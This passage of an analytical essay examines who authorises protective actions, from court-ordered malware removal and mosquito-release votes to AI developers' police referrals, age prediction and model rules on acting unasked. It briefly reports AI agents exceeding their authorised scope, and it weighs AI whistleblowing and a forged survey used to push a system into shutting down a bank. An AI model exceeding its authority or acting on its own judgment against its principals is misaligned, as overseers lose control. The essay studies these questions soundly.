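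In both operations, a judge decided on an application from the agency that wanted to act. Owners had no vote and no practical chance to refuse beforehand. The government undertook to notify them, directly or through their internet providers. Owners notified after the action can complain or sue, but they can no longer prevent it, even if they object on principle to government agents entering their servers.

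Any consent threshold would have been low here. An infected computer can threaten other people's computers, so part of the benefit went to third parties, and an owner could not exclude that part by refusing. The danger to each owner was also small if the tests were sound. If that danger was 0.1% of the benefit to each willing owner, the formula for dangerous protection, with harm given five times its normal weight, would require only about 0.5% of owners to accept. The important safeguard was therefore the check on whether the danger was that small. That check was weaker than it looks, because the judge heard mainly from the agency that had run the tests.

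### When a whole place must decide

Mosquito control cannot exclude individual households. In November 2016, the mosquito control authority in the Florida Keys put a trial release of genetically modified mosquitoes to two non-binding votes on the same day. The company Oxitec had designed the mosquitoes to shrink the local population of a species that spreads dengue and Zika. A majority across the county supported the trial, but a majority in Key Haven, the small neighbourhood the authority had proposed as the site, opposed it.

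Whether the trial had majority support therefore depended on which voters were counted. The county's voters could expect any eventual protection from disease, while the people of Key Haven would have lived with the experiment. If a county-wide majority decides, Key Haven's opposition carries no separate weight. On Bowen's account it would, though how much would depend on how dangerous the mosquitoes were, and the regulators had judged the risk to be low. The authority's elected board approved a trial but looked for a site elsewhere, which respected the local result without letting it block the whole plan.

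Releases began in 2021 in other parts of the Keys. By then Oxitec had replaced the 2016 insect with a newer strain. Federal and state regulators had assessed it and the local board had voted for it, but there was no second referendum. At most, voters had agreed to the general idea when it involved a different product. Residents who hosted release boxes did so voluntarily, but neighbours who objected could not keep the insects out.

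The World Mosquito Program, which began in Australia, releases mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to transmit dengue. In a randomised trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, areas with releases had far fewer cases of dengue than areas without. The programme has sought authorisation from communities without relying on a ballot alone. Its staff explain the plan widely, survey residents on their awareness and acceptance of it, and keep a system for answering complaints. A reference group of local people then judges whether the programme has engaged with the community as it promised. The survey is one piece of evidence among several, and the reference group can notice problems that a percentage would not show, such as opposition concentrated in one street or a language group that nobody contacted. The weakness of this arrangement is that the programme helps to set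 up the group that judges it.

In some American towns the council or water board decides whether to fluoridate the water, in others the voters do, and some states have required larger water systems to do it. In Portland, Oregon, the city council approved fluoridation in 2012 and voters overturned the decision the next year. In 2025 Utah and then Florida passed laws that ended it statewide, including in towns whose own institutions had chosen it. Referendums usually require a simple majority of the votes cast. That majority may be a small share of the people who drink the water, and it includes no children, whose teeth are the main reason for adding fluoride.

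People who are outvoted on fluoridation can partly avoid the result. Opponents can buy bottled water or a suitable filter, and people who want fluoride can use toothpaste or ask a dentist for treatment. These alternatives cost money, which is hardest on the poorest people. But they reduce what each side loses by being outvoted, and Benbaji's procedural argument works best when those losses are small. A town could strengthen the argument by paying for the filters.

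### Procedure in place of a number

Of these practices, only the votes used a numerical threshold, a simple majority, and the vote in the Keys was not binding. In the other cases, a board, a judge or an elected body decided under rules that limited the action, with some mix of notice, refusal and later review, and did not have to show that 36% or 51% of the affected people agreed.

This is partly a matter of convenience, since the population at risk was often unknown when the decision had to be made. But procedure can also do things that a threshold cannot. It can limit an agent to deleting one program. It can require somebody other than the protector to examine the protector's estimate of the danger, which was the input to the formula that nobody could be trusted to set alone. It can keep an opt-out available to people who object, and it can stop an action that turns out badly, whereas a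 referendum won in 2016 does not alert anyone when the product changes.

Whether an institution's procedure can replace agreement depends on what happens to the people who refuse. If a court authorises deleting a web shell from a server against the owner's wishes, the owner can object to the intrusion but, if all goes well, ends up with a more secure server. A court could follow the same steps with equal care before authorising a measure that gave every unwilling person a one-in-ten chance of death. With a warrant, the protector would not be acting on its own authority, and officials might be obliged to carry the measure out. But the people exposed to the danger would still be owed a justification beyond the judge's approval.

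## What protective action do AI systems take now, and on whose authority?

As of late 2026, AI developers take most protective steps without seeking a judge's approval, which the FBI needed before it could delete malicious software from other people's servers. The company writes the policy, an automated system looks for cases that fall under it, and an employee decides what to do in the more serious ones. Depending on the measure, the people affected may have agreed beforehand, or may find out only afterwards or not at all.

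### Alerts to friends and parents

Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature, asks for the user's permission more clearly than any of the other measures. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to approach the contact first. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the alert gives only the general reason for concern and includes none of the conversation, and the company tries to finish each review in under an hour.

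Because each user decides only about their own alerts, the feature needs no threshold. Like an advance directive, it relies on permission given before a crisis. But users can remove their contact at any time, so someone in crisis who sees the warning can withdraw that permission. Respecting the withdrawal makes sense if it is valid, which is hard to judge when the person may be suicidal. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not reflect what someone is going through, but gives no rate for false alarms or missed crises.

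Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts but cannot read the conversations. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told the technology site Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested these safeguards by running more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026.

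In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers set up more than a dozen new teen accounts with linked parents and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that the broader testing produced four alerts, all from accounts with longer histories. The institute suspects that alerts depend on how much worrying material an account has accumulated rather than how serious any one conversation is.

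OpenAI disputes the test. It told Common Sense that alerts become available only three hours after a parent links the accounts, and it believes most of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense replied that only some of its accounts were within those three hours. The results therefore don't give a reliable rate of missed alerts. But even if the delay explains every missing alert, it matters to parents who link the accounts because they are worried about their child that evening.

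The institute also measured what ChatGPT told the teenagers themselves. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis response. ChatGPT supplied a hotline number for 33% of those prompts before the launch of the teen version and 23% afterwards, which is a fall from about 66 prompts to 46. Counting every kind of crisis referral, it still missed more than one in four after the launch. (The institute takes some of its money from industry, and Engadget names the OpenAI Foundation as one funder.)

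California's Adam's Law, which covers crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks, will give some of these measures legislative authority from July 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) notes that OpenAI endorsed the law and that ChatGPT failed the institute's tests on all three measures.

### Reports to the police

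OpenAI can report users to the police without their agreement. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They pass the most worrying cases on for deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Users can appeal a ban, but the description mentions no way to contest a police referral and no commitment to tell the user about one.

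OpenAI set its own standard for referring users to the police and has already changed it. In June 2025 it banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Reviewers had considered telling the police but found no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had since made its criteria more flexible (O'Leary, 2026). A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and OpenAI would now refer the same account. The looser standard should catch more attackers, but it will probably also send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

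*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, by its own count, made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell how many referrals concerned a real danger.

ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI, so 200 referrals is about one per five million users. Events this rare are difficult to detect accurately. Suppose 1,000 users in a billion are planning violence, and an automated system flags 90% of them but also 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones. Human review is then essential, but even very careful reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly referred one in 10,000 of the harmless users who were flagged, the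 police would receive 100 false reports.

In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, doubts that current technology can reliably distinguish a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks a credible threat can be recognised only from a pattern of behaviour over several sessions. In the same article, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, warns that monitoring tools could flag members of minority groups more often, and the legal scholar Bryan Choi says that current law does not give a chatbot the "special relationship" that a therapist has with a patient. Courts have therefore not clearly given AI companies a duty to warn possible victims.

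For now, the company largely decides whether to report a threat. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) allows it to hand over user data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Governments made 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. In the following three months, OpenAI made more referrals on its own initiative than it had received content requests in those six months.

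Child sexual abuse material is different because US law requires companies to report what they find. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the same six months. In November 2026 it also released a new image classifier for other organisations to use. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* gives the company's early internal results. Reviewers had 48% fewer images to check, the classifier found about as many abusive images as the old system, and an image it flagged was about twice as likely to contain abuse as one flagged by the old system. The results don't include either system's error rate. About 20% of the new classifier's flags would be correct if 10% of the old system's were, and about 80% if the old figure was 40%.

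Anthropic also reports some users to the police. A Florida woman had been using Claude, its AI model, as a diary. An automated system flagged one entry, a human reviewer judged it a credible threat and told the police, and she is now charged with making a written threat. Anthropic's stated ground for such reports is that it may share user information in limited emergencies to prevent death or serious injury (Business Today, *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*). Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals by the company in six weeks and says it has published no threshold for either. Brinsa runs a consultancy and was writing on his own site, so the claim needs confirmation from a stronger source.

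### Limits based on a predicted age

OpenAI also restricts what some people can do before they have shown any sign of danger. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the company automatically places users in the teen version if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. The estimate draws on factors such as the age of the account, the hours when the person is active and the topics they discuss. It can change, so an adult may lose the adult version after using it for months.

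Users are told of this decision and can reverse it if it is wrong. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says they will receive an email and a prompt to verify their age, which adults do through an outside company called Persona. Only the account holder can do this, not a parent, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. An adult must give up some privacy to leave the teen version. When OpenAI announced the plan, it called this "a privacy compromise for adults" that was worth making, 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports.

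The system can miss teenagers. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute registered as adults, and over many days of testing none of their accounts moved to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The system can also misclassify adults. If 900 million adults used ChatGPT and the system were right about 99% of them, it would still place nine million in the teen version. Lowering the bar for treating someone as a teenager usually catches more teenagers but also misclassifies more adults, so a useful error report would give both rates.

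In October 2026 OpenAI announced that teen accounts would no longer receive practical information about weapons or security systems that could be misused, even with no sign of violent intent. Adults misclassified as teenagers would therefore lose more than before. A locksmith, for example, would lose help with ordinary work until she proved her age.

Under another change in the same announcement, ChatGPT will give every user less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Users cannot opt out, and even a historian cannot get an exemption by verifying her identity. The change is meant to protect possible victims of future attacks, most of whom OpenAI has no way to ask for consent.

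ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation automatically if someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such conversations. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and then, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, an update every six months. Those reports could include the error rates that are missing now.

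### Repairing software that everyone uses

AI systems also protect people by finding flaws in shared software and writing repairs. A repair to a widely used program can protect millions of people who never asked for it. OpenAI's Daybreak programme supports selected defenders who do this work. Restricting access makes sense because attackers could use the same model to find flaws, but it means that a company chooses which defenders get help first.

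The company that provides the model usually doesn't make the final decision on a repair. In open-source projects, the maintainers decide whether to accept a proposed change. Good practice is to report a flaw to them privately before making it public, so that attackers don't learn of it first. Users may see a line about the repair in the release notes. An organisation that runs its own machines can delay the update, while customers of an online service get whatever version the provider installs.

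A software repair may leave the flaw open, or close it and break something else. False reports also waste the time of maintainers, who are often volunteers. In January 2026, the developer of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, stopped offering rewards for reported flaws after receiving too many worthless AI-written reports.

Developers have published more about how many flaws their systems find than about how often the repairs fail. When OpenAI introduced its security agent Aardvark in October 2025, it said the agent had found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects. That implies it missed 8%, but doesn't show how many of its reports were false alarms. The same month, Google said its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security repairs to open-source projects in six months. Human researchers reviewed each repair first, but the total doesn't show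 how many they rejected.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, offers a better comparison. In its final in August 2025, automated systems from seven teams found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, or about 80%. But a repair that passes its tests may still be wrong. You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu examined AI-written fixes for ordinary software bugs that a popular benchmark had counted as correct. They found that 7.8% failed the projects' own full set of tests, and that nearly 30% made the software behave differently from the human developers' fix, though some of those differences were harmless. These results date from 2025, and the better models released since then may make fewer mistakes.

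The consent threshold for a software repair depends partly on how much harm a faulty repair could do. If a repair breaks the software on one machine in 10,000, an update to 100 million machines will disrupt about 10,000 of them. Some may belong to hospitals, where an hour's failure is much worse than in a household. Testing the repair on a few machines first reduces the danger by letting maintainers stop the update before a mistake reaches everyone.

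### What developers tell their models about acting unasked

In each of these arrangements, a person or a fixed policy controls whether the most serious step is taken. For example, an Anthropic employee, not Claude, decides whether to call the police about a diary entry. In published documents, Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models to respect this division of labour.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model. Claude should take into account instructions from three kinds of "principal", which are Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Operators can narrow what Claude does for users, but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. For example, Claude should direct a user to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the operator says.

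Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Anthropic wants Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, and it places many limits on Claude intervening in harms that nobody has asked it to address. The absolute prohibitions also restrict only Claude's own actions. For example, Claude must never help anyone make a biological weapon, but it is not tasked with stopping every such weapon. A model that followed the constitution would refuse to help plan an attack, but it would not break into the plotters' computers to stop it.

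Anthropic's constitution for Claude also considers whether Claude should report serious wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. It grants that this could be right in principle once other options have run out. For now, it asks Claude to basically rule this out, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. Claude may instead raise concerns, ask for further authorisation or decline to continue. The case for ruling out unauthorised reports could weaken if Claude's judgement improves and society sets up ways to handle them.

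OpenAI's Model Spec reaches a similar position through a "chain of command". OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from developers (the businesses that Anthropic calls operators), then those from users, and defaults fill the gaps. The December 2025 edition gives models no authority to act directly on OpenAI's broad aims, such as benefiting humanity. It also rules out acting as an enforcer of law or morality, such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. If someone faces imminent physical danger, the model should try to prevent the harm through the conversation, by warning the person or urging them to get help. It should not take unrequested action or violate the user's privacy.

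Under both documents, therefore, permission can come from the model's developer, the business deploying it and the user. The law mostly serves as a limit. Neither company wants its model to break the law on an operator's orders, but neither document gives the model a general job of enforcing it. Neither document gives the public as a body a role in granting permission. The closest either comes is Anthropic's request that Claude should, where feasible, act in ways that a wide range of people could reasonably accept, and take seriously those who would object, which resembles hypothetical consent.

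In tests during 2026, AI agents from leading developers exceeded the scope people had authorised, so a written limit does not guarantee compliance.

### Asking the public about the rules

Developers have sometimes invited the public to help write these rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

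Software sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and the organisers favoured statements that did well in every group, not just with a majority of participants. A statement's score is the product of its support in each group. Suppose 80% of participants belong to one group and 20% to another. A statement with 95% support in the first group and 40% in the second has 84% support overall, but scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks higher. This makes it harder for a large group to outvote a small one that strongly disagrees.

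Anthropic used the resulting principles to train an experimental model. It performed about as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics tests and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The exercise had little direct effect on Anthropic's products, though the company later added one of the principles, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules it used for Claude 3. The participants did not settle the question that matters most for protecting populations. Some proposed that an AI should put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and others that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare.

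OpenAI funded ten outside teams in 2023 to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and compared their preferences with its Model Spec. The preferences mostly matched the Spec, and where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and kept others as they were.

Participants in these exercises advised the companies, which kept the power to decide. They were asked how a model should behave in conversation, not when a company should call the police or restrict an account. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts while writing its 2026 constitution, but it did not put the text to a public vote.

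Elected officials have had more direct influence on the rules for police referrals. After meeting Canadian ministers in February 2026, OpenAI agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and work with the government to strengthen the referral criteria. OpenAI's O'Leary also promised periodic reviews of the thresholds at which the company's automated systems flag possible violence. Canadian voters can hold those ministers to account, but OpenAI also applies its criteria to users in many other countries whose governments were not at the meeting.

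## Should these thresholds govern AI systems?

When OpenAI or Anthropic decides whether to call the police or limit an account, the decision doesn't depend on how many of the affected people agree. Very little has been published on whether it should. The closest work is a mathematical paper by Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, about which of several options a society should count as having consented to, given what each member thinks of them. One of its examples is an autonomous energy grid, whose operators must decide what it may do without human approval.

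In Dong and colleagues' model, people rate every option and also mark the ones they find acceptable. The simplest rule requires a fixed share of people to accept an option. The researchers suggest that some settings might need 90% and others only 40%, but they don't say how to choose the percentage. They also point out that this rule cannot distinguish scattered, mild dislike from the strong objection of a united minority.

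Dong and colleagues therefore add a minority veto. A group can block an option if all its members reject it and all place it near the bottom of their rankings, and larger groups can block more options. Under the version they favour, which also requires majority support, a united 20% can block roughly the quarter of options it likes least. They tested their rules on 319 sets of AI answers to ethical questions. In 50 of the sets, plain majority rule accepted at least one answer that a minority should have been able to block.

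Unlike a simple count, the veto takes the strength of an objection into account. But a ranking shows only which option a person prefers, not whether she would lose a pleasant view or her life. The favoured version also keeps the majority requirement, so the four pacifists in the elevator could forbid the rescue of the fifth passenger.

### The same standard as for a human rescuer

Another approach is to apply Parry and Bowen's harm-based rules to AI systems unchanged. Nobody seems to have defended this in print, so it is extrapolated from the human case.

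The best argument for holding AI systems to these thresholds is that the thresholds protect the people at risk, whoever the rescuer is. If a passenger can forbid others to use the benefit to him to justify a killing, he can presumably forbid a machine to do so too. The fifth passenger's claim to be saved doesn't depend on who holds the rifle either. If a human rescuer needs only one willing passenger but a robot needs three, she may die just because her rescuer is a robot.

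This argument is convincing about what makes a rescue permissible once the facts are known, but a rescuer first has to find out who accepts, how dangerous the rescue is and whether something safer would work. An AI system may be better or worse than a person at this, and its mistakes may spread further. The same threshold could therefore apply to both, with the AI system needing stronger evidence that the threshold has been met, or a check by someone else, before it acts.

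### When asking is cheap

A passer-by with a rifle has time to ask five people at most, but an AI system can ask a million and answer their questions. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that AI systems don't tire and can often talk to people at lower cost than humans can.

This weakens the usual excuse for treating silence as agreement, that people cannot answer. An AI system will therefore more often need explicit acceptances to meet the same threshold.

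Answering still takes people's time. If a million people each spend three minutes on a question, that adds up to 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Users who were asked about every minor filter would soon press "yes" without reading. Requests would also reach some people more easily than others, since a company has its customers' addresses but usually not those of bystanders. And some attacks spread while most people are asleep and can't answer. It makes more sense to ask in advance about a few serious kinds of action, and to ask again if the details change.

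### Persuasion and valid consent

An AI system that can ask people for their views in a million conversations can also use those conversations to change their views. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions.

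The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they say. An unrestricted system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters.

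Persuasion does not by itself make consent invalid. If a doctor persuades a frightened patient to have an operation by explaining it well, the patient's consent is better informed than her refusal was. But in these experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. Someone who accepts a protective measure because of a false claim about its risks has not given informed consent, and probably won't know that the claim was false.

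The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the average shift had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Acceptance won in a quarter of an hour is therefore a poor basis for a measure that will last for years, unless the protector asks again. The experiments used paid volunteers and questions about British policy, so they don't show how many people would change their minds about a danger to their own home.

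A protector can reduce the problem by having an independent body ask for consent. That body could check the claims in a short description, send the same description to everyone, and keep the protective system out of the conversation. Limiting the system to short messages would help less, because it would still be as persuasive as a champion debater. The protector must also watch for attackers who use an AI system to talk people into refusing protection.

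### The unilateralist's curse

Even if people's answers are reliable, a protector can still misjudge whether an action will do more good than harm. The danger grows when several protectors could each act alone. Suppose an action would do harm overall, and five protectors, judging independently, each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one acts. With 20 protectors, that chance rises to 88%.

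Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of *N* agents independently has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the probability that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*. The agents may all want what is best for everyone, and be as likely to underestimate the action's value as to overestimate it, but the most optimistic of them decides for the rest. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

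AI systems run by different companies could easily be in this position. If five security firms each have a system that can cut off a suspicious network, whether the network's users stay connected depends on whichever system is quickest to flag a threat.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this situation should become less willing to act alone. The agents can share their evidence, or each can require a stronger case before acting. In one version of the model, the true values of possible actions and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of one. A lone agent should then act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

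The same arithmetic is a reason against giving many people a veto. If any one of five reviewers can block a good action, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it bad, they will block it 41% of the time. Requiring more people to approve an AI system's actions makes harmful rescues less likely, but it also makes reviewers more likely to block good ones.

A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that the history of people acting alone does not support conformity, and says that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection has some force against a general rule for people, because societies have often been wrong about their dissenters. It applies less to automated systems that can take the same step in thousands of places before anyone has time to object.

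### Copies that share their mistakes

The 41% figure applies if the five agents make their mistakes independently, but copies of one AI model often won't. If five copies see the same evidence and always make the same mistakes, they are in effect a single agent, and the chance that at least one acts wrongly is only 10%.

Identical copies of an AI system can't check one another. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful action. If five independent agents voted, the chance that at least three would wrongly approve it is 0.9%. With five identical copies, the chance would stay at 10%, and any mistaken verdict would be unanimous. That unanimity might reassure a developer, even though the other four votes add nothing to the first. Real copies often see different information, so their errors will usually be only partly correlated.

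A passer-by who misjudges an elevator rescue makes that mistake once, but a model that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack may do so on every network it protects on the same day. Automated defences can also trigger one another. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which states program their border drones to answer any crossing with force, and each response triggers a larger one until the fighting kills almost everyone. The scenario is deliberately extreme, but milder versions are easy to imagine, such as two security systems that each treat the other's countermeasures as an attack.

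Someone with different information, or at least a different kind of system, should therefore check the estimate of the risk. The number of people who must accept a given risk stays the same.

### When somebody else could act

The checker may be a better protector. *Necessity and Other-Defence* argues that a harm can be unnecessary, and therefore wrong, because another defender would stop the same threat with less harm. In one example, a villain is about to pull a lever that will drop his victim into a swamp full of crocodiles. The victim can save himself by shoving the villain away, but this would knock over a bystander, and a crocodile would bite off two of her toes. If a rescuer can and will stop the villain without hurting anyone else, the victim should leave the defence to the rescuer, even though the shove is the least harmful option available to him.

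The paper is about people and states, but its argument extends to AI systems. Suppose a system can stop a fraud only by cutting off a whole telephone network, but the police can and will arrest the fraudsters within the hour. The system should not cut off the network, even if almost everyone at risk would accept the loss of service.

The case is harder when nobody knows whether the police will come. In *Necessity and Other-Defence*, whether a defender may act then depends on what is at stake. A man tied to a trolley track may divert the trolley and break a bystander's leg if being hit would kill him, even though a slow-moving rescuer will probably stop it in time. If the trolley would only break his legs, he may have to wait for the rescuer, because he can recover and receive compensation. Similarly, an AI system should be more willing to wait when the threat is to money that can be repaid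 than when it is to people's lives. The paper adds that a defender may have a duty to get the better-placed defender to act. For an AI system, that would mean raising the alarm early and giving the authorities the evidence they need.

Governments that use defensive AI already seem to leave authorisation to humans. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) looked for government systems that defend computer networks autonomously. Every publicly disclosed system it found only detects threats and raises alerts, and a human analyst authorises each action.

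The argument from necessity doesn't justify preferring human decisions as such, though. If a public agency would order the same shutdown an hour later, waiting prevents no harm and gives the attacker another hour. Anyone who thinks the system should still wait needs a different reason, such as the agency's authority or accountability.

### Prior authorisation by an accountable body

If a passer-by throws a grenade, the bystander's family know whom to blame. But if an AI system causes the same harm, the developer and the company that deployed it may blame each other, and both may blame whoever supplied the data. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026), which models how people judge harm, says that people cannot punish or forgive an AI agent and so look for a person, company or government to hold accountable.

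This supports a stricter standard for AI systems than for humans. An AI system could take a protective action that endangers people who have not agreed to it only if enough people accept the action and an accountable body has authorised it beforehand. Nobody seems to defend exactly this combination, but some recent work defends parts of it.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* describes the minimum governance that might make an autonomous defensive system acceptable. The state would publish a review like the one international law requires for new weapons, and the system could not disrupt or destroy anything outside the state's own networks. Legislators would review its logged actions within 30 days, and an operator could switch it off at any moment. This system passes on the paper's own scores, but three independent raters all scored it below the required level, and the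 paper calls the approval its weakest claim. It also acknowledges that defensive systems are often designed without a real-time override.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, reach a related conclusion about AI systems that break secrecy to protect the public. They think a system should be able to report its own producer's wrongdoing, but only through channels set up by an institution for that purpose. A report would normally go to the company's compliance staff, and in urgent cases straight to an independent auditor or a regulator. The institution would check that the system had proper access to the information and that the evidence didn't contradict its claim. Slavkovik and colleagues add that the law hasn't yet settled who is liable when a report is wrong.

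A body that must approve each action may be too slow to stop a fast attack. It can partly avoid this by approving kinds of action in advance, with limits on the harm they may do. People facing a threat that nobody foresaw would still be at risk. A defender of the human standard will say that these people may die only because the system had to wait for approval.

The strength of this objection depends on what the authorisation is for. If it is only meant to make someone answerable, a government could instead make the deploying company liable for everything its system does, and the system would not have to wait. If it is meant to catch shared mistakes and inflated claims of consent, liability is a poor substitute because it comes after the harm. The stricter standard is therefore most convincing for actions that could do serious harm on a large scale.

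### More freedom for small, reversible steps

A looser position would let AI systems take low-risk, reversible protective steps without first showing that any particular share of people agrees, since asking a million people before making a trivial change seems excessive. This general position is also an extension of the human case, but *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* (2025) makes a similar argument about systems that protect the public from manipulation. It recommends what it calls medium-risk measures, such as slowing the spread of harmful content, rewarding good behaviour and educating users.

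*Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* argues that doing nothing about automated manipulation could be the less ethical choice, because the harms of manipulation and of countermeasures are easy to misjudge. Manipulation mostly harms society as a whole, and does so indirectly, while countermeasures affect particular people in ways they can easily point to. A protector who attends only to the obvious complaints will therefore do nothing. Bostrom and colleagues provide some further support, since the unilateralist's curse is milder when others can undo a mistake.

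The looser position is a smaller exception to the harm-based formula than it seems, because the formula already requires only a tiny share of people to accept an action that can do very little harm. The position adds permission to act before asking, as a bank does when it holds a suspicious payment.

Slowing the spread of content is a much harder case for the looser position. The platform can restore a post's normal reach at any time, but this achieves little if the post was about an election that is already over. The writer may also never learn that fewer people saw the post, and so have no chance to object. The looser position is plausible only if a step can be reversed before it does serious damage and the people affected know about it. The step should also end automatically unless someone renews it, because a system could otherwise build up a large restriction out of many small ones.

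### Only what the principals have authorised

The most restrictive position is that an AI system may take no protective action beyond what its principals (its developer, the business that deploys it and its users) have authorised, even if everyone at risk would welcome it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current rules for their models come close to this.

The best argument for requiring the principals' permission is that, under any consent threshold, the system itself has to decide whose answers count, whether they are valid and how much harm the action would do. It could get any of these judgements wrong or talk itself into acting. An attacker could also show it a forged survey in which 80% of the public ask it to shut down a bank. The forged survey would not be enough if the system needed its principals' permission. A human rescuer usually has no principals to ask, so the human case provides no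 direct precedent for this requirement.

The obvious drawback is that the principals may be absent, slow or wrong. If all five passengers begged for rescue and the robot's owner had said nothing about elevators, all five would die. Worse, the principals may be the threat. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) warns that "a system that obeys formal authorization alone can become an instrument of captured power." The paper would have the system consider whether the people giving orders remain accountable, whether they have excluded those affected, and whether anyone can still challenge the decision afterwards.

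Letting the system judge whether its principals are legitimate brings back the original problem, because a system that may disregard any principal it judges illegitimate has in effect authorised itself. Slavkovik and colleagues' proposal handles this better. They describe an AI system as having at least two masters, its producer and its user. If the producer is the wrongdoer, the system can use the reporting channel to tell an auditor or a regulator what it has seen, and people decide what to do next.

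A principal's permission also doesn't show that an action is right. *Right-to-Act* (2026) separates who may act from whether a particular action should go ahead, and points out that an authorised actor may still produce an action that shouldn't. It proposes requirements that an action must meet separately, so a high score on one cannot make up for failing another. On this model, even a very popular action would need a principal's authorisation. It would also need enough acceptance from the people affected, and would have to be justified to those it endangered.

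### An internet provider's decision

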